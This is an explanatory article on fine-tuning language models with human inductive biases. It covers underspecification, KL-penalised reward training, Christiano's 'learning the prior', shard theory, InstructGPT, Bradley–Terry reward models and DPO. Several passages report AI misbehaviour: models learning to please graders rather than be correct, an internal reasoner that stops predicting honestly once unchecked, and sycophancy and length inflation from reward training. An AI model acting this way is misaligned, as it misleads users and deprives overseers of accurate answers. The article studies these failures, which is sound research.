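# Building human inductive biases into the fine-tuning of language models

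## What an inductive bias is, and how fine-tuning changes one

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train one on an enormous body of writing and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards so that it answers questions, declines certain requests and responds in a certain style. The smaller set cannot cover every situation in which the model will be used. In the rest, the model's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Researchers have tried to replace or correct that bias with a human one, with methods that range from asking people which of two answers they prefer to training models on recordings of brain activity.

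In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as anything, apart from a perfect fit with the examples seen so far, that decides which generalisation a learner picks. Gordon and desJardins later adopted and broadened this definition. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice or error, and people have inductive biases too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats them as something every learner needs, because many solutions fit any body of data. It takes the large amount of text that language models require as evidence that they lack human-like inductive biases.

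An inductive bias can be hard or soft. A program that can fit only straight lines has a hard bias, because no amount of data will make it fit a curve. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for soft biases. For example, a program could fit a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the points lie on a line, many polynomials pass through all of them and the penalty makes the program choose the line, but it can still fit a curve when the data call for one. A prior expresses an inductive bias as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before the learner sees the data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which deals with language learning, likens the biases of large neural networks to soft priors rather than to hard limits on what a network can learn. This suggests that fine-tuning can change these biases,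 though later training can change them back.

### Why no dataset is enough

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. After seeing it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. Yet 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit these observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them return each possible value for 0. In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them return each possible value for any given unseen input. More observations reduce the number of functions that fit, but the split stays even. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore still assigns probability 1/19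 to each possible output for 0, just as it did before the observations.

One rival to the obvious guess is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The added product is zero at all three observed inputs, so the function fits the data, but it returns 9 for 0. It looks contrived, though it is hard to say why. The standard advice in statistical learning theory is to choose from a small family of functions, and there are only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But Ebtekar et al. construct another family of exactly 361 functions that includes the cubic, so the size of the family alone can't justify choosing the line. That preference comes from the person looking at the numbers.

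Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't teach a learner which functions to expect. They apply the same count to whole problems instead of single inputs, and conclude that past problems don't narrow down the next problem, just as past inputs didn't narrow down the answer to the next input. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each wired to compute one function, that die when they give a wrong answer. After three days, every survivor handles 4, 8 and 11 correctly. On the fourth day, the survivors do no better than chance unless some functions were already more common than others in the founding population.

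These results are less bleak in practice, because real datasets have patterns and compress well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) recounts an older theorem of this family, which gives every learner an average accuracy of 50% on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems. Nearly all of those problems are patternless noise. The paper also reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and that language models with random, untrained weights shared this tendency. So networks start with a bias toward simplicity that suits many real problems. It may not suit what people want from a model, because "write more words" is a simpler rule than "be right", and a learner biased toward simplicity could well learn it instead.

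### Two rules that fit equally well

Underspecification means that several different behaviours fit the training data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a whole training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out cases of the same kind as the training data. They trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records while varying details as trivial as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. The resulting predictors performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests of behaviour that the ordinary tests did not cover.

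Underspecification differs from the case where the training data favour the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which did help to predict the diagnosis in its training data. In an underspecified problem, the right and wrong rules score equally well, so choosing a rule by its score does not favour the right one.

Suppose every answer a language model was rewarded for was both correct and long, so the rules "be correct" and "be long" explain the data equally well. Suppose also that the model's prior puts 0.2 on "be correct" and 0.8 on "be long". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that rule holds, and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the likelihoods are equal, the probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.8 no matter how many such examples there are.

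Now a person adds one example that separates the rules, say a short correct answer marked as better than a long wrong one. Let the probability of that judgment be 0.9 under "be correct" and 0.1 under "be long". The new probability of "be correct" is

```
(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69
```

A second such example raises the probability of "be correct" to 0.95. An equally strong example against it would instead lower the probability from 0.69 back to 0.2. The person contributed the knowledge of which example to add, which the first ten million answers could not supply. The person could also have changed the prior itself. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, the same single example would raise "be correct" to 0.9.

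Response length is a real example of this. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that rewarding only the length of a response reproduces most of the improvement chat models get from training on human feedback. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training the open model Qwen3-8B on rewards increased its average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses averaging 1,178 tokens, so better answers did not require the extra length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions explain the same human comparisons, however large the sample, so more feedback alone does not remove the ambiguity.

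### From pretraining to rewards

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of training. In pretraining, the network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across a large corpus, which for Meta's Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss favors good answers only to the extent that they are common in the corpus.

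Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. The model learns to imitate an expert's responses to prompts, where the expert is usually a person and sometimes a stronger model. In reward-based fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments.

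Chasing the score without restraint ruins the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the highest expected reward (a policy being the model regarded as a chooser of responses) puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on the few that tie for the top. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

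```
J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
```

Here x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the tuned model π, and r the reward. The reference model π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the tuned model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how heavily to penalize this divergence.

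The objective has an exact solution:

```
π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)
```

The tuned policy π\* is the reference policy π₀ times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the solution gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

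Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1 their weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.718 ≈ 1.087, so the second response's probability rises to 1.087 / 1.687 ≈ 0.64. At β = 0.5 its multiplier is exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and its probability rises to 0.83. It stays below 1 because the penalty for going further would outweigh the extra reward. At β = 1, the objective (expected reward minus the penalty) is 0.40 for the unchanged model, 0.08 for a policy that always gives the better response, and 0.52 for the tilted policy.

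The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. In the example of correct and long answers, one human judgment multiplied the odds by nine, as does a reward gap of about 2.2β between two responses. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the tuned model does too, however high the reward.

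The reading has limits. Its proponents concede that it does not explain why expected reward in such training rises roughly with the square root of the divergence. Actual training also only approximates the solution. Many developers now omit the penalty, a practice that Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe as common and follow themselves in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. Without the penalty, little besides the starting weights and the limited length of training keeps a model near its old behaviour.

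This prior also differs from the one in the worked example because the reference model assigns probabilities to responses, not to rules such as "be correct". The ambiguity between rules is in the reward, r. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) makes this ambiguity explicit by writing the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, which are properties of text, such as flattery or formality, that researchers can detect in a model's internal activations. If one score stands for correctness and another for length, the tilt multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor for each, and the model becomes more long-winded as it becomes more accurate. The sum assumes that the concepts vary independently, which they often don't in real text. Still, it shows that a human bias can enter through both the model that fine-tuning starts from and the reward that tilts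 it.

### Measuring a bias before and after

Akata and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes how a model generalises, as well as how it answers prompts like those in the training set. They showed Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy points from an unknown curve and asked for the value at a new point. They then checked which Gaussian process, a statistical model with an explicit prior over curves, made the predictions most likely. On curves with one input, the predictions fitted a prior for jagged curves best and a prior for smooth curves worst, whereas people tend to expect smooth curves.

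The team next fine-tuned the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, on smooth curves for up to 10,000 steps. Supervised and reward-based training both moved its predictions toward the smooth prior and reduced its errors on new curves. After supervised training, its predictions on jagged curves tended to fit worse, a sign of overfitting, but reward-based training improved the fit on both smooth and jagged curves.

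The evidence that the untuned model starts with a jagged prior is weaker than the evidence for where training leaves it. A jagged prior spreads its predictions widely, so it gives a decent likelihood to almost anything. After a correction for this, smoother priors fitted some of the untuned predictions better. The problem affects the comparison before and after training less, because that comparison holds the prior fixed. Curve-fitting is also very different from deciding how to answer a person.

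### Two senses of "in the loop"

Keeping human bias "in the loop" may mean two things. In the first, people intervene during training. For example, Bhalla and colleagues show a user the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses in a dataset, and the user decides which ones the language model may learn. In the second, a model of human judgment is built into the data, the loss or the representations, so nobody has to intervene while training runs. Zeng and colleagues trace one such model to studies of perception and of how people choose transport. In this model, a person compares the values of two options with random noise added to each, so the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage over the other.

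Many methods use both human judgment and a formula for human choice. People label pairs of responses, and the formula then interprets the labels. The distinction matters mostly for errors, because a person watching the training can notice something odd and stop it, while a wrong formula makes the same mistake on every example.

The work has no single name and appears under alignment, preference learning, learning from human feedback, reward shaping and the "steering" of inductive biases. Some papers also use "inductive bias" for nearly the opposite of a human contribution. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the heading "aligning through inductive bias" for heuristics by which a model improves itself without an external training signal. One such heuristic is to sample several answers to a question and trust the most common one. This heuristic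 is an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, but people supply none of the judgments.

### Four tests of robust alignment

Alignment is robust if the intended behaviour persists on new prompts, in changed circumstances, after further training and under strong optimisation. A human bias built into a model can persist under some of these conditions but not others.

The easiest test is to try new prompts of the same kind as the training data. This catches memorisation but little else, since the predictors that D'Amour and colleagues trained all did well on it and still diverged. Checking how a model behaves in changed circumstances requires tests aimed at the particular rule in doubt. One can compare results across subgroups, draw cases from a deliberately different source, or change a single feature that should not affect the output and see whether it does. For example, if the rule is "be correct",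 padding an answer with empty sentences should not change its score.

Developers, and customers after them, go on fine-tuning a model, so the effects of further training matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave across many unrelated questions. The damage is uneven, and the model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well it would score on them afterwards. So how much a later round of training undoes earlier training seems to depend partly on the state of the model when that round begins.

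Under strong optimisation, a model exploits whatever its reward leaves unconstrained. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a learned reward with a penalty for length. Its responses got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though its multiple-choice accuracy held. Neither the overconfidence nor the loss of accuracy appeared when the researchers set the penalty to zero. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a bias that training has removed from one that has moved elsewhere, so an evaluator has to examine what the optimised model itself writes.

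## The argument for borrowing human priors

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a network's own prior determines which one it learns. In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that this is a safety problem as well as the reason networks need so much data. He proposed giving networks a human prior instead.

Part of Christiano's worry, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* reconstructs it, concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A model could learn to answer accurately, or it could learn to give whatever answer looks best to the people grading it. On questions the graders can check, the two policies score about the same. Christiano suspects that the second is simpler, because it deals only with what people can verify. If so, a model biased toward simplicity would learn it.

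The other problem is that a prior broad enough to cover every computable pattern also covers programs that have priors of their own. Christiano imagined a programming language so clumsy that a program does nothing interesting unless every character appears ten times. The shortest explanation of a large dataset in that language may well be an interpreter for a better language, followed by a program written in the better one. In the same way, a network with a poor prior might do best by developing an internal reasoner with a good one. That reasoner might predict well only because doing so serves some aim of its own, and it could stop once nobody was able to check. Christiano said he did not know how serious either problem would be in practice.

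### Learning the prior

He illustrates his proposal, "learning the prior", with forecasting. Let D be a set of questions from the last few years with known answers. The task is to answer questions about the coming years. If D were small, a person could learn from it and forecast a random sample of the new questions, and a network could be trained on those forecasts to answer the rest as the person would. The network would only have to generalize between questions of the same kind, because the person would already have made the step from past to future.

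D may hold billions of examples, though, and nobody can read that many. So the scheme searches for a text, Z, that states the background assumptions a person would need, and gives each candidate a score:

```
score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)
```

The sum runs over every question x and answer y in D. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text Z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to y if they assumed the text was true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the normalizing constant, and people supply both factors. Each judgment concerns either the text or a single question, so no one has to read all of D.

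The search needs far more judgments than people can make. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes how networks would supply the rest. People compare pairs of candidate texts and pairs of answers, and networks learn to imitate these comparisons. As the search reaches unfamiliar texts, people judge some of those too, and the networks train again. Finally, people read the winning text and use it to answer a sample of the new questions, and another network learns to answer the rest as they would.

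Suppose D contains a question about each of four past epidemics, asking whether each infected person passed the disease to more than 2.5 others on average, and the answer is yes every time. One candidate text states that this average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 3, while a rival text gives the range as 1 to 3. Someone who accepts the first text gives each yes a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for someone who accepts the rival. Over four epidemics, the first text's likelihood is 16 times the rival's, so the first text ends up more probable unless people initially found it less than one-sixteenth as plausible as the rival.

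In Barnes's example, the data can't correct a poor human prior. Every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs stands on snow, but the new photographs include huskies on grass. One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, while another describes it as any picture with a lot of white in the lower half. Suppose people using either text give the right label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 labelled photographs, which adds −10.5 to each text's log score. If people give the first text a prior of 0.01 and the second 0.00001, the totals are −15.1 and −22.0. The gap of 6.9, a factor of 1,000 in probability, comes entirely from the priors, so adding more snowy photographs doesn't change it. People then label the huskies on grass correctly because they are working from the first text.

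### When the text grows too long to read

If Z were only a few pages of assumptions, the resulting forecasts would be what Christiano called "human-level" only in a restrictive sense. They would be worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on D, and probably worse than those of a network trained directly on D, which would give developers a reason to use the network instead. To compete, Z has to contain roughly everything such a network would learn, which might fill a library.

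Christiano proposed having AI systems help people use the library, Z. In debate, two models argue over what to predict if everything in Z is true, each citing short passages from it, and a person judges the argument. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of a model. If Z is too long even to store, another model can produce any part of it on request.

An obvious objection is that the search takes a lot of computation, because it has to train several networks while it looks for Z, and text is discrete, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Christiano suggested that people could propose candidate texts and a model could learn to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve this kind of engineering problem.

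It is less clear that words can hold the knowledge. Barnes doubts that instructions about protein folding would help a person much, and notes that a blind labeller would need a text that worked through a photograph pixel by pixel. She suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, so that the labeller could read off "floppy ears" or "fluffy coat". The notes might be wrong. For example, a part that detects snow could be labelled "husky" and fit the training photographs just as well. People would have to notice that nothing about ears or fur feeds into that part and mark the whole account as implausible. About a year after his original proposal, Christiano came to think that Z would have to resemble the structure of the ordinary network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the scheme may then reduce to interpretability, the study of what a trained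 network's parts compute.

Scoring a huge Z seems even harder. A person labeling one photograph needs only the passages about similar dogs, but Prior(Z) is the probability that the whole text is true. If Z contains 1,000 statements, each with probability 0.99, the chance that all are true is about 0.00004 if they are independent, but 0.99 if they are either all true or all false. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how the statements are related, and people can think through only a few of them at once.

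Judging small groups of events and combining the results can mislead people about the whole set. An example adapted from the same review uses a four-sided die and the three events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each event has probability 1/2, each pair occurs together with probability 1/4, and all three occur together with probability 1/4. If "2 or 3" replaces the last event, the single and paired probabilities stay the same, but all three events can never occur together. A dishonest debater could therefore cite correct figures for every pair and still mislead the judge about the whole. Geoffrey Irving, who works on debate, hoped that researchers could learn which arrangements allow this and either rule them out or leave a safety margin.

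Even a perfect Z would not guarantee a safe model. The last network learns from a finite sample of human answers, and one that gave a disastrous answer once in ten million questions would probably pass training. Christiano accepted this but replied that developers can at least use his scheme to find the right answer in new cases, and that no amount of testing helps without it. That seems a fair defence of the idea, though Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The division of labour looks like the most usable part, because people decide how a lesson carries over to new circumstances and the network only imitates them.

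### People as evidence about how values form

A separate argument starts from the fact that many people grow up honest and caring. In 2022 Alex Turner, who credited the approach to Quintin Pope, complained that alignment researchers often began with idealised mathematical agents and asked how to make one want something simple, such as diamonds. Some people already value diamonds, so there must be a process that produces this value, whereas there is no guarantee that a scheme devised on paper would do so.

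Turner and Pope argue that evolution shaped how people learn, and that each person's values then grow out of that learning and their experience. This is their answer to the common objection that evolution produced human kindness under pressures no AI will face. An engineer could study how people learn without repeating evolution, much as aircraft designers used the principles of bird flight to lift loads no bird could. One reader compared this argument to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but doesn't help until someone finds a way to extract it. Another replied that people had tried hard to harness nuclear energy but had made no comparable effort to study humans for the sake of alignment.

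Their own account, shard theory, holds that values grow from simple built-in rewards. A baby who likes juice learns to value grabbing the pouch, then moving toward it, then working out where it might be. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience and found that it resembles known kinds of conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people come to value. Genetic evidence also complicates the theory. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits put average heritability at 49%, and political values are about 40% heritable. Heritability describes differences between people and does not show how any value forms, so these figures don't refute the theory. But they suggest that the built-in part matters a good deal, and a language model doesn't have it.

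In 2024 Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues published a roadmap for using neuroscience in AI safety, an approach often called NeuroAI. They assessed seven proposals, including detailed simulations of the brain, fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, and inferring the brain's loss functions. They worried most about speed, because the capacity to record from neurons doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while they put the doubling time of AI computing power at six to ten months.

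Few people work on the idea under its own name. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of research agendas, has an entry titled *Human inductive biases*. Its theory of change is that people learn "trust, honesty, self-maintenance, and corrigibility" (willingness to accept correction), and that if researchers understood how, future AI systems might learn them too. The survey estimates that the equivalent of four people work on this full time, compared with more than 500 for the usual approach of adjusting models by their outputs. Of the five pieces of work the entry lists, two concern vision, two concern decisions and one is a project plan, so the listed work is still some way from explaining how people learn to be honest.

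### The case against human biases

The same process produces both kind and cruel people. Mineault and colleagues concede that people wage war, favour those close to them and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries. In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might learn as the brain does, points to high-functioning sociopaths to show that a brain can be highly capable without any built-in motive for compassion. He thinks such a mind would be easier to build than a compassionate one.

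Decent behaviour may also depend on circumstances that an AI system would not share. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he often pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A system powerful enough never to be caught would lose that restraint. But he also notes that people take pride in being honest, and that some care how they would look to a fictional character, whom they can't deceive or bribe. He went back and forth for a long time on which consideration is stronger.

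People also make systematic reasoning errors, and human raters pass some of them on to the models they train. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that natural selection may have shaped some human values in ways that give people no good reason to trust them. If so, a model that faithfully copied human values would copy the untrustworthy ones too.

Byrnes thinks human sympathy relies on inborn responses to faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch, most of which a model trained on text never encounters. He also thinks a good upbringing would not make up for missing drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: Two paths forward*, he recalls families who raised wolves or chimpanzees with great affection and ended up badly injured.

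*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. If so, a language model could learn them too. The essay, which is openly speculative, also argues that low-level rewards help connect these concepts to behaviour. A text model could therefore know what honesty is without being motivated to act honestly, and fine-tuning might supply that motivation.

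### All human biases, or only some

Most of these objections apply to copying people wholesale, which few of the proponents want. Christiano's scheme uses people's sense of which assumptions are plausible and what follows from them. It requires them to judge well where the data don't settle a question, because nothing corrects their mistakes there, but it doesn't require them to be kind.

Byrnes would also be selective about drives. In a hypothetical future AI built on the brain's principles, he would keep the rewards people get from others' happiness and approval, and leave out pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He believes separate brain circuits produce these drives, so a designer could turn one down without turning down another, but he expects side effects and suspects that some good and bad drives can't be separated. Sympathy alone might lead a powerful system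 to keep everyone blissfully drugged, so he relies on the desire for approval, and the pride and respect for others' wishes that grow from it, to counter this.

If an AI resembled people in every respect, their behaviour would be direct evidence of how it would behave. That evidence no longer applies once designers drop some drives, strengthen others and leave out the body and the childhood. Byrnes concludes that designers would need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and he describes the textbook that would explain this as "yet-to-be-written".

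## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The usual way to train a language model on human judgments is to have people compare responses to the same prompt, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method requires no theory of how people form their judgments. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the standard early example.

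### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three stages. In the first, contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) learned to predict which response in each pair the contractor had ranked higher.

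The third stage used no human labels. The model wrote about 256,000 answers to another 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored each one. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The team also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because without it the model got worse at reading comprehension and translation. The final training run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

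OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labelling, after a screening test that checked, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so their preferences went into the data too. They told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

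The labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The tuned model could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. The evidence for this is a set of selected examples, though, and the model sometimes answered in English anyway.

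The models that labellers preferred were not always more truthful. On the TruthfulQA test, tuned models generally did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model that labellers preferred did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size.

### What the formula assumes about people

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

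```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))
                      = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))
```

The probability that the preferred response is chosen is σ(gap), where the gap is its score minus the other response's. This probability is 0.5 for a gap of 0, 0.73 for a gap of 1, and 0.88 for a gap of 2. The loss for one pair is −log σ(gap), which is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

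According to Zeng and colleagues, training a reward model on human comparisons assumes that people can compare any two responses, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes that the noise in their judgments is independent from one response to the next and always follows the same Gumbel distribution. Fitting one reward model to everyone's labels further assumes that a single scale of quality suits everyone.

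Groups of people easily violate these assumptions. Suppose three labellers rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula fits these preferences best when all three answers have the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, though the actual split is two to one.

The formula also can't distinguish noise from lasting disagreement. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same reward gap, that rate would fit labellers who each choose the better answer 84% of the time, a gap of about 1.65. It would also fit a group in which 84% always favour one kind of answer and 16% always favour another. The formula would treat that minority's preferences as noise. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller, so the data could seldom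 show the difference.

Near-certain preferences cause another problem. If everyone prefers the same answer, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two answers' rewards becomes, and a large enough reward outweighs any KL penalty. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) describes an alternative, identity preference optimisation, which maximises the probability of being preferred without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula still works well in practice, though. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently did better than several other losses for training reward models.

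### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the same assumptions allow training without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, starts by rearranging the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to give the reward as r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z(x), where π\* is the best policy and π₀ is the reference model.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Writing y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the other, and putting the model in training, π, in place of π\*, gives the loss for one pair:

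```
loss = −log σ( β log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) )
```

The reward gap between two responses can be computed from the two models' probabilities. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The logarithms of these two changes differ by log 4 ≈ 1.39, and multiplying by β gives the reward gap. At β = 0.5 the gap is 0.69 and the predicted preference is 0.67, while at β = 0.1 the gap is 0.14 and the predicted preference is only 0.53. To reach a gap of 1 at β = 0.1, training has to multiply the odds between the two responses by exp(10), or about 22,000. For a 200-token response, this is a change of only about 5% per token, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens.

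Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. A pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the model's implied reward for the preferred response is 1 point lower than for the other, and 0.27 if it is 1 point higher. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

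DPO makes training simpler but still assumes a single reward scale and Gumbel noise. It also relies on comparisons, which determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Comparisons also leave the reason for each choice ambiguous, which is a more serious problem.

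### What a comparison leaves unsaid

A label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If the preferred answer was correct, polite, longer and closer to the user's opinion, a reward model could learn to reward any of these features or some mixture of them.

A few mistakes by labellers can make the wrong feature predict their choices as well as the right one. Suppose labellers see 100 pairs of answers, and in each pair only one answer agrees with the user. In 90 pairs the user is right, so the agreeable answer is also the correct one, and the labellers always choose it. In the other 10 the user is wrong, and the labellers mistakenly choose the agreeable answer in 5 of them. "Prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the agreeable answer" then each predict 95 of the 100 choices. The labellers were wrong in only 5% of all pairs, but in half of the pairs that could distinguish the two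 rules, and one more mistake would make "prefer the agreeable answer" the better predictor.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of comparisons Anthropic had collected, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. The review also cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

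Fine-tuning can also amplify a small bias in the reward. If the reference model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and agreeing adds one point of reward, the rate rises to 76% at β = 0.5. This figure is calculated from an idealised objective. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence from actual models is mostly observational, and that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or an interaction between them is responsible.

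Labellers who follow their instructions can also teach a reward model the wrong preference. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to labellers, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. The labellers may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned to favour hedging even where the answer was obvious.

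*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers always discards most of what the person knew. This is true of more data of the same kind, but not of all comparisons. In the example, a hundred extra pairs in which the user is wrong would distinguish the rules if the labellers checked the facts. Liu and colleagues included 8,504 roughly similar pairs, in which the rejected responses look well written but contain specific errors. However, someone has to suspect that the model might learn the wrong rule before building such pairs.

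### Pushing a flawed reward too far

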